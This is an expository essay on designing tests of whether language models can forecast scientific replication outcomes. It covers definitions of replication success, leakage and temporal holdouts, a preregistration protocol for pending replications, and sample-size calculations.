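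A test of scientific judgement should measure how well a model forecasts beyond what simple cues can predict. Suppose 40 claims have similar p-values and sample sizes, and all test main effects. A rule based on those features would give every claim nearly the same probability. A model that still ranked the claims correctly must be using other information, such as whether a measure is weak or a mechanism is implausible.

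A model that predicts replication better than the p-value does could still be relying on shallow cues. One is wording, which a language model reads and which Herzenstein and colleagues found improves predictions even when a long list of other features is included. Another is implausibility. In the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, Hoogeveen and colleagues conclude that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate. People with no training in research methods can often recognise such findings. Beating the p-value is therefore better evidence of judgement than a good score alone, but it isn't conclusive.

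### Reputation

The more accurate participants in Wintle and colleagues' study also more often mentioned reputation, such as that of a research field. This can be reasonable, because if most findings in a field have failed to replicate, a new claim from that field should start with a lower probability. The forecaster still has to decide whether this particular study is better than others in the field.

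Knowledge about the particular finding is harder to classify. A model's training data may include a report that a close variant of the experiment failed, or years of blog posts doubting the effect. As with earlier replications of the same claim, using this knowledge is legitimate but makes the item a poorer test of judgement, because the model could forecast accurately by repeating the bloggers' conclusions without evaluating the study itself.

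Whether it is a problem for a model to rely on a study's reputation depends on what the forecast is for. A funder deciding which findings to replicate wants the most accurate forecasts available and has no reason to hide a study's reputation from the model. A journal editor who wants to use the model on new submissions needs to know how accurate it is without that information, because nobody has criticised those papers yet.

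More superficial signs of status are doubtful guides to whether a finding will replicate. Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, report that work by authors with more publications and citations replicates better, that university prestige makes no difference, and that findings with more media attention replicate less well. These patterns come from their text model's forecasts for more than 14,000 papers, nearly all of which nobody had tried to replicate, so they may partly reflect how the model works.

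A tester could measure how much a model relies on reputation by asking for one forecast from the full paper and another from a description without the title, authors or journal. However, the model may recognise the study anyway. In the audit of cancer trials described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 could often give a trial's exact registry number from its design alone. It may be safer to choose obscure studies. Wintle and colleagues excluded ten claims because media coverage might have told participants the outcome, and a tester could leave out widely discussed findings even when their replications are still pending.

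### Thirteen definitions of success

A forecast score also depends on how the organisers define a successful replication. SCORE's success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen criteria, which *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* defines roughly as follows:

| Criterion | A replication succeeds if… | Papers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | the two studies combined show a significant effect in the original direction | 75% |
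| Small telescopes | its data don't show that the effect is too small for the original study to have had a 33% chance of detecting it | 69% |
| Bayesian meta-analysis | the two studies combined give at least moderate evidence of an effect | 59% |
| Prediction interval | its effect is within the range expected from the sampling error in both studies | 51% |
| Subjective interpretation | the replication team or the project's coordinators consider it a success | 51% |
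| Replication Bayes factor | its data fit the original effect better than no effect | 50% |
| Statistical significance | p < 0.05, with the original pattern | 49% |
| Sceptical p-value | its data would persuade someone sceptical enough to dismiss the original result | 49% |
| Correspondence test | the two effects are equivalent or differ only trivially | 45% |
| Sum of p-values | the two studies' p-values add up to less than 0.07 | 42% |
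| Original confidence interval | its effect is inside the original study's 95% interval | 39% |
| Bayes factor | its data alone give strong evidence of an effect | 35% |
| Replication confidence interval | the original effect is inside its own 95% interval | 29% |

The rates differ partly because the criteria measure different things. Meta-analysis gives the highest rate partly because it includes the original study, which was always positive. The criteria based on confidence intervals can count a replication as a failure because its effect is much larger than the original effect.

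The replication teams' verdicts nearly always matched whether the result was statistically significant (a correlation of 0.98). The median correlation across all pairs of criteria was only 0.51.

The choice of criterion can completely change a forecaster's score. In this made-up example, the forecasts are probabilities of success, and the effects are in standard deviations:

| Study | Original effect | Replication effect (95% interval) | Forecast | Significant in the original direction? | Original effect inside the replication's interval? |
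|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 (0.10 to 0.30) | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| B | 0.40 | 0.25 (−0.04 to 0.54) | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| C | 0.30 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.40) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.40 | 0.02 (−0.10 to 0.14) | 0.2 | No | No |
| Brier score | | | | 0.045 | 0.295 |

The forecasts are excellent by the first criterion and worse than always forecasting 0.5 by the second. The base rate is 50% under both criteria, so it can't explain the difference. The forecaster correctly expected study A to find a real but smaller effect, and whether that counts as a success depends on the criterion.

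The same problem affects programs that learn from past replications. Yang and colleagues trained theirs on the verdicts of the replication teams, who judged that 39% of the studies succeeded. Lee points out that 68% of the same project's studies succeeded when researchers combined the original and new data. She argues that a program trained on the first measure shouldn't be used to decide how much confidence a claim deserves, because that should depend on all the evidence.

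### Why a failed replication doesn't prove a claim false

Even with an agreed criterion, luck affects the outcome. Altmejd and colleagues give the example of a set of real effects, each tested with a 90% chance of detection. Someone who knew that every effect was real would still be wrong about one replication in ten. The best possible forecast for each replication would be 0.9, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.09 instead of zero.

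Vu and Faridani calculate how much a replication should change our minds about a finding in experimental economics with p = 0.05. Before the replication, there is a 16% chance that the true effect is close to zero. If a replication of the same size fails, the chance rises only to 21%, but if it succeeds, the chance falls to 2%.

An example with 100 such findings shows why. Sixteen have effects close to zero, and about 75 of the replications fail. Nearly all of the 16 fail, but so do about 59 of the other 84, because the original studies were too small to detect most of those effects reliably. Near-zero effects therefore make up only about 16 of the 75 failures. SCORE's failures are stronger evidence because its replications were usually larger than the originals, with a median sample of 545 compared with 206. But a large replication can still fail because its participants or procedure differ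 from the original's in some way that matters.

A successful replication doesn't prove a claim true. Suppose a study finds that people who take cold showers have fewer sick days, and concludes that cold showers prevent illness. If healthier people are more likely to take cold showers, a replication with the same design will probably find the same pattern. A forecaster who spots this flaw should still predict success, and will get the same score as one who missed it. A forecast score measures how well someone predicts the results of particular studies under a particular rule, which is a different skill from judging whether the original explanation is right.

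### Tests that would reveal more

Changing one feature of a study at a time would test a forecaster's understanding more directly. Suppose two planned replications of the same claim differ only in size, with 100 people per group in one and 400 in the other. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, their chances of success are about 29% and 81%. If there is no effect, both chances are about 2.5%. A forecaster should therefore give the larger study a higher probability of success, unless it is sure that the effect is zero.

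Altmejd and colleagues' program would probably do badly on such matched pairs. They report that it poorly captures the benefit of a larger replication, because replication sizes varied too little in its training data. It could therefore predict ordinary replications fairly well while missing something any statistician would know.

No one seems to have tested forecasters on deliberately matched pairs of replications, probably because each pair needs two new studies. The 36 pairs of training runs described earlier used this design for machine learning, but all of them tested the same change. For replications, Herzenstein and colleagues came closest by comparing studies within six papers that each contained both a study that replicated and one that didn't. Most of the differences in wording between these studies matched the pattern in the full sample. But the studies that replicated also had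 lower p-values, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording or of any one design feature.

Altering the descriptions of studies is much cheaper, because the test needs no new outcomes. A tester could change a p-value from 0.001 to 0.04 and check that the forecast falls. The tester could then restore the p-value, rewrite the text in a different style and check that the forecast barely moves. BrainBench also used altered abstracts, but to test whether models could identify the real result. Altering descriptions can show what influences a forecast but not whether the forecast is accurate, so it would have to accompany a test with real outcomes.

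Effect-size forecasts are less likely to be right by luck than yes-or-no forecasts. Altmejd and colleagues also had their program predict each replication's effect as a fraction of the original. On the 21 new experiments, the correlation between predicted and actual fractions was only 0.25, and many of the predictions were close to one half. The program often predicted correctly which studies would succeed, but it predicted the size of the effects poorly.

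Forecasting effect sizes also makes a test less dependent on one definition of success. Someone who predicted an effect of 0.20 for study A in the example could have worked out the right answer under both criteria. Forsell and colleagues asked researchers to forecast two measures of success for the same 24 replications in *Predicting replication outcomes in the Many Labs 2 study* (2019). Language models have already forecast effect sizes in the economics trials, though those trials mostly tested new effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes that language models tend to overestimate behavioural effects, so a test should score whether the predicted effects are the right size as well as whether they are in the right order.

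Testers can also score the reasons a model gives for a forecast. A model can give good reasons that had no influence on its answer, so asking experts whether the reasons sound convincing isn't enough. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead measures whether an explanation helps a forecaster predict an experiment's result. The forecaster predicts the result from the experiment's description alone, with the explanation written for that experiment, and with an explanation borrowed from another experiment. Ning and colleagues then subtract the average error with the matching explanation from the average error in each of the other two cases. The first difference is positive if the matching explanation improves on the description alone, and the second is positive if it helps more than the borrowed one.

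In 72 machine-learning experiments on predicting the toxicity of chemicals, the average error was 0.0206 with the description alone, 0.0204 with the matching explanation and 0.0202 with the borrowed one. Neither kind of explanation clearly improved on the description, though the borrowed explanations may have been almost as relevant as the matching ones because they came from experiments that made the same change to the same task. Both kinds reduced the gap between two forecasts of the same experiment by about 60%, so more consistent forecasts are not necessarily better informed. In a separate check, an explanation written by the researchers reduced the error by 2.6 percentage points, so the forecaster could benefit from a good explanation.

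The same method could work for replications. One model would write its reasons for expecting success or failure, and a second would forecast with and without those reasons. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset contains people's written reasoning about 4,000 claims, which could provide a human comparison. But only a small share of those claims have replication results, and these are now public, so a test of current models would need new claims.

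## What each design rules out, and how to run a test on pending replications

The tests described so far differ most in whether the outcomes existed, and were already public, when the forecasters answered. The table orders the tests from those on results that had been public for years to those on events that had not happened yet. According to *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences*, the four early prediction-market projects all collected their forecasts before running the replications, so these projects come near the end of the table.

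| Test | Outcomes at forecast time | Studies | Main baseline | Ruled out | Not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saynova and colleagues | Public for years | 14 | Always "replicates" | Very little | Recall, luck |
| BrainBench and SciPredict | Published, after many of the models' cutoffs | 200 abstracts; 405 questions | Human experts | Recall, for models with early cutoffs | Hints in the wording |
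| GPT-4 on the survey archive | Known, but many unpublished at the cutoff | 70 | Pooled human forecasts | Recall as the main explanation | Familiar ideas, prompts tuned to known results |
| Vivalt | Published after the cutoffs | 21 to 36 | Zero or average effect | Most recall | Early drafts, selective reporting |
| Center for Open Science, rounds 1 and 2 | Withheld | 262 claims, at most 164 papers | Always 0.5 | Reading the published results | Private leaks, use of the p-value alone |
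| Center for Open Science, round 3 | Mostly finished | 41 claims | Always 0.5 | Recall by models trained earlier | Results posted early, luck |
| Bansal and colleagues | Produced for the test | 269 changes, 8 competitions | Chance | Recall of the exact result | Knowledge of similar solutions |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | Planned, perhaps partly under way | 28 | Survey average | Reading published results | Early data, luck |
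| SCORE's human forecasts | Mostly not generated | 37 claims | Chance | Most leaks | Luck, selection of feasible studies |
| Four early markets | Not generated | 103 findings | Survey average | Recall of the outcome | Use of the p-value alone |
| Holzmeister and colleagues | Not generated | 26 | Survey average | Recall of the outcome | Selection by price, luck |
| ForecastBench | Not generated | Thousands of questions | Superforecasters, market prices | Recall of the outcome | Copying the crowd, correlated bets |

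Recall becomes harder and then impossible as you go down the table, but the other problems remain. A trader in Holzmeister and colleagues' market couldn't have known any outcome, but could have done fairly well using little more than the original p-values.

Luck matters in any small test, especially one with many entrants. A forecaster that picks 0.28 or 0.72 at random for each of 26 claims has about a 1.4% chance of scoring 0.20 or better. If 15 teams each submit three sets of forecasts made this way, the chance that at least one of the 45 sets scores that well is about 48%.

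No test in the table had an identified language model forecast the results of replications that were clearly still pending. For the replications that had clearly not begun, people made the forecasts or, in Altmejd and colleagues' test, a simple statistical program did.

### Why dated tests expire

A temporal holdout works only for models whose training ended before the outcomes became public. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* includes a set of 136 cancer trials whose registry status first became final on or after 1 December 2025, GPT-5.5's cutoff. Only 43 of them became final after Claude Opus 5.5's cutoff in June 2026. Restricting the set to those 43 reduced the number of trials that had stopped early from 35 to 9 and widened the 95% interval for GPT-5.5's AUC from 0.55–0.74 to 0.35–0.79.

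Using the older trials would have given GPT-5.5 a much higher score. Its AUC was 0.84 on 675 trials that had nearly all reached their main completion date before the model's cutoff, and 0.65 on the 136 later ones. The later trials may have been harder to predict, so memory may not account for the whole difference.

A model's knowledge of papers can drop sharply from one month of publication to the next. *Priced Guidance* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the titles of 849 papers featured on Hugging Face and asked what each paper had done and found. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 100. The average was 87.9 for papers from November 2025 and 52.6 for those from December. The study's test set excluded any paper on which at least one of its models scored 80 or more. Under a rule like this, the test set for every model is limited by what the most knowledgeable one already knows.

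Test files can also end up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have not been through the later stages of training, could reproduce complete questions and reference answers. Giving no credit for those items changed the models' ranking.

*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) describes benchmarks that regularly add new material to avoid testing models on text they were trained on, but notes that a recent publication date alone doesn't ensure that the text is new to the model.

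If a team records a model's forecasts in January 2027 and the replications finish in 2028, later training can't leak the outcomes into those forecasts. The score will mean the same thing in 2035, though it will describe only the model that made the forecasts. The same claims can't test a newer model once their outcomes are public, which is why *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes live questions as expiring when they resolve. Old forecasts can still be useful for comparison, as when Zhang and Stadie used ForecastBench's archive to look for leakage in GPT-5.5.

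### A protocol for pending replications

Suppose an organisation wants to test several language models on replications that other teams are about to run. It could do the following:

1. Choose the claims before seeing any forecasts. Holzmeister and colleagues listed all the papers that met their written criteria, dropped three of the 44 as impractical, and picked one main finding from each of the rest. If there are too many claims, draw a random sample from those that teams have already agreed to replicate. In SCORE, teams started replications for only 198 of 1,500 eligible papers, and that is where the sample lost most of its representativeness.
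2. Fix each replication's plan and the rule for success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* gives the example of a 2009 study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A new version could use Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, and a forecaster needs to know which. The rule must also say which tests count. Eight of Chandrashekar and colleagues' 28 outcomes depended on more than one test.
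3. Choose one main measure and one main baseline, and write down how to treat missing forecasts and missing outcomes.
4. Freeze the model version, the prompt and the documents that the model will read.
5. Switch off web search, or save everything it returns. A search can't find an outcome that doesn't exist, but it can find a market price or a critic's blog post. Running each model with and without search would show how much this helps.
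6. Collect forecasts from people and from simple rules. People should get the same documents as the models and answer without seeing the models' forecasts. Metaculus hides its professional forecasters' answers from the bots in its contest so that the bots can't copy them. One of the rules should use only the original p-value, with its probabilities fixed in advance.
7. Publish a hash of all the forecasts before data collection starts, so that any later change will show.
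8. Keep the forecasts from the replication teams until they have finished, and don't let those teams forecast their own studies. A team that knows a model gave its study a 5% chance might be tempted to stop early.
9. Score every claim on the original list by the rules from steps 2 and 3, including claims whose replications the teams abandoned.

The third step matters because the choice of measure can decide whether a forecaster looks good. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model can be nearly 100% accurate at predicting whether a post will get at least ten shares, because few posts do, but a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation.

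Hofman and colleagues propose filling in one form before training a model and another before testing it. The first covers the question, the data, the measures and the baselines, and the second covers the finished model and any changes of plan. Six doctoral students tried this, and when asked what they would do if the test accuracy was disappointing, three described steps that involved going back to the test data. In a test on pending replications, nobody can do that until the outcomes arrive, and the published hash prevents anyone from changing the forecasts afterwards.

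If the file is short, someone could work out the forecasts by hashing every possible version, so the organisers should add a long random string to the file before hashing it. They should also list every hash in one public register and promise to release all the files. Otherwise, a team could publish hashes for 20 sets of forecasts and later reveal only the best one.

### What to freeze

A provider may answer a request with a different model from the one the tester named. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* reports two rounds of forecasts, collected a few days apart in October 2026. In the second round, Google answered requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash with the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the AUC rose from 0.815 to 0.868. The tester should therefore save each reply in full, including the model version reported with it. With an open-weight model, the tester can also keep the weights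 and run the model again later.

In the first collection, the program that extracted the forecasts took the first number in a short reply and the last number in a long one, so it misread some replies that began with a trial's code. It also saved only the first 80 characters of each reply. The second collection required a fixed answer line and saved each reply in full.

Repeating the same prompt can also give different forecasts. Across six runs of the same 150 trials in the study, the typical forecast moved by about 2 percentage points, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash jumped between 0% and 100% on 21% of the trials. The plan should specify how many times each model will answer and how the tester will combine the answers. Averaging five runs is reasonable, but the tester shouldn't choose the best of five after the results come in.

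The documents need to be frozen before data collection because later updates can reveal the result. A trial registry first lists the planned number of patients, then replaces it with the actual number, which is usually lower if the trial stopped early. In the cancer trials, the ratio of the two numbers alone had an AUC of 0.755 for predicting which trials would be completed. The planned number alone had an AUC of 0.455, no better than guessing. A replication's project page could reveal its result in a similar way, for example if the team recruits a second group of participants only when the first result is unclear.

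### Claims that never get a result

Some replications will fail to finish. SCORE completed 164 of the 198 it started.

If a replication stops partway, the team can apply the success rule to the data it has, as long as the plan sets a minimum sample for this. If there are no usable data, the organisers can calculate the score twice, first assuming that every missing outcome went against the forecaster and then that every one went in its favour. For example, a forecaster might always give a probability of 0.28 or 0.72 and score 0.24 on 41 claims. With another five outcomes missing, as in the last round of the Center for Open Science's contest, its score on all 46 would be between 0.22 and 0.27, so the organisers couldn't tell whether it had beaten 0.25.

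The tester needs a different rule for missing forecasts, because a forecaster could improve its average score by skipping hard questions. The tester could count each missing forecast as 0.5.

### How many claims a test needs

A calibrated forecaster that gives every claim a probability of either 0.28 or 0.72 is on the right side of 0.5 for 72% of the claims and has an expected Brier score of about 0.20.

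| | Share of claims | Squared error | Gain over always saying 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right side of 0.5 | 72% | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Wrong side of 0.5 | 28% | 0.52 | −0.27 |

The average gain is about 0.05 per claim, but the gains vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 0.20. The standard error of the average over $n$ claims is therefore $0.20/\sqrt{n}$. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the expected gain must be 2.8 standard errors, so

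$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.20}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 125$$

For other calibrated forecasters of this kind, with a true Brier score of $B$, the average gain is $0.25 - B$ and its variance is $4B(0.25 - B)$. This gives

$$n \approx \frac{31.4\,B}{0.25 - B}$$

| True Brier score | Independent claims needed |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 125 |
| 0.22 | 230 |
| 0.23 | 360 |
| 0.24 | 750 |

Testing an overconfident forecaster takes more claims. One that always gives a probability of 0.1 or 0.9 and is right 76% of the time also scores 0.20, but its occasional large errors make its average score less certain, so the test would need about 360 claims instead of 125.

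A test would probably need more claims to show that a model beats a rule based on the p-value than to show that it beats 0.25, because the difference is likely to be smaller. If the model is better by 0.02 and the difference in squared error has a standard deviation of 0.15, the test needs about 440 claims.

Most replication tests so far have been much smaller than this. Chandrashekar and colleagues calculate that with 28 studies they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between prices and outcomes only if it was at least 0.43. Under the stricter significance threshold they preferred, the correlation would have to be at least 0.57, about as high as in the pooled early markets.

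The organisers also have to allow for replications that don't finish. At SCORE's completion rate of 83%, they would need to start about 150 to get 125 outcomes.

### Why several claims from one paper count for less

Two claims from the same paper often share participants, measures and authors. If the original sample was unusual, both claims may fail to replicate for the same reason, and a forecaster who misjudged one will probably misjudge the other.

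If each paper supplies $m$ claims, and the forecaster's gains on two claims from one paper have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ claims are worth about

$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With three claims per paper and a correlation of 0.5, each paper counts as 1.5 independent claims. The test would need 250 claims from about 83 papers to match 125 claims from separate papers. SCORE's 274 claims from 164 papers are worth somewhere between 164 and 274 independent claims, depending on how closely the claims within a paper go together.

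Extra claims from the same paper may still be worthwhile, because testing a second claim on the same participants usually costs much less than starting another replication. The analyst should then calculate uncertainty by paper instead of by claim.

### Delay, retired models and expense

The journal accepted Holzmeister and colleagues' paper in October 2024, almost three years after the traders made their forecasts. A language model that had forecast alongside them would have predated ChatGPT.

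Companies now replace their models much faster than replications are completed. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) lists 20 models that four companies released between August 2025 and May 2026. By the time a set of replications is finished, the models that forecast the results may no longer be available. Their scores are still valid, but a funder can't use them to judge how well the current models forecast.

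One way to reduce this problem is to start a new batch of claims every few months. Each new model would forecast all the claims for which data collection had not begun. The same open-weight model could forecast every batch, so the organisers could see whether later batches were harder.

Running replications also takes far more resources than forecasting their results. The replications by Holzmeister and colleagues averaged 1,018 participants, so 125 of that size would need about 127,000. The New York Times reports that SCORE grew to include 865 researchers, though they did much more than run replications. A model can answer thousands of forecasting questions in a few days.

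It therefore makes sense to add forecasts to replications that other people are already planning. In the project that supplied Chandrashekar and colleagues' 28 studies, more than 400 students at the University of Hong Kong have completed over 120 replications, close to the 125 in the calculation above. But the coordinator chose studies partly for their influence, and a model has probably read a lot of discussion of well-known studies.

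### Cheaper substitutes

The closest substitute is a set of completed replications whose outcomes are withheld. The organisers can score forecasts as soon as they arrive and test new models until the results become public. The Center for Open Science scored forecasts on 262 SCORE claims this way within a few months. To show that nobody altered the outcomes, the organisers could publish a hash of the results file before collecting forecasts.

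This design is weak because it relies on everyone who knows the results to keep them secret. The scores can also reveal outcomes if teams can submit repeatedly, because a team could change one forecast and see whether its score improved. Limiting the number of submissions and delaying the scores would prevent this.

Forecasts of new, small experiments don't need to be kept secret if they are made before the experiments are run. Bansal and colleagues' experiments took at most 15 minutes each, so researchers running a similar test could publish forecasts in the morning and have the results that evening. But the 269 usable results came from only eight competitions, about 34 from each. Even if the correlation between results from the same competition were only 0.05, the 269 would provide about as much information as 100 independent results. Forecasting these experiments also draws on knowledge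 of machine learning, and a model that does it well may not be good at judging psychology studies.

Short online replications might be a reasonable compromise. They are much slower than small machine-learning runs, but they test the right kind of claim, and recruiting people online can be quick. A test limited to them would still leave out field trials, long-term studies and anything that needs a laboratory.

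A developer could choose between prompts using withheld outcomes or small experiments, and save the pending replications for the final test. Those replications are slow and expensive, so they would be used only on methods that had already done well in cheaper tests.

### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas and colleagues use data that exist before the model does, whereas in a test on pending replications the model exists before the outcomes. They want to prevent p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives the desired result. This is easy with a language model, because the researcher can keep changing the prompt.

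Under their method, a researcher develops an analysis on current models and preregisters it, along with a rule for which future models are eligible. When the first eligible model is released, the researcher runs the analysis on it. This prevents the researcher from tuning the prompt to that model, because the model wasn't available when the analysis was preregistered.

They tested this on two tasks where the right answer was "no effect". In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, though suitable AI tools were not yet widely available. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time.

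The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings. They counted a result as hacked if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. A combination that produced a hacked result on one model failed to do so on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%).

For the diaries, this is about what we would expect if the tuning gave no advantage on the next model. Of the 184 usable results in Thomas and colleagues' table, 44 (24%) passed the 53% threshold, so a combination picked at random would have failed about 76% of the time. The method therefore seems to remove most of the benefit of tuning, but the threshold is still lenient, since by their own calculation a conventional significance test would require 59%.

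Preregistering a test for the next model doesn't prevent leakage. With published replications it could make leakage worse, because a newer model is more likely to have been trained on the results. Preregistration works better when the outcomes are still pending. The plan could name the kinds of future models that are eligible and fix the prompt for all of them. Each new model would then forecast the claims still pending at its release, and nobody could adjust the prompt to suit it.

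The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families, setting limits on things like price and the share of invalid answers, and deciding in advance what to do if a company retires a model or launches a new family. The wait for the next eligible model would be short compared with the time a replication takes. From a random day in the period they studied, it averaged 14.5 days.
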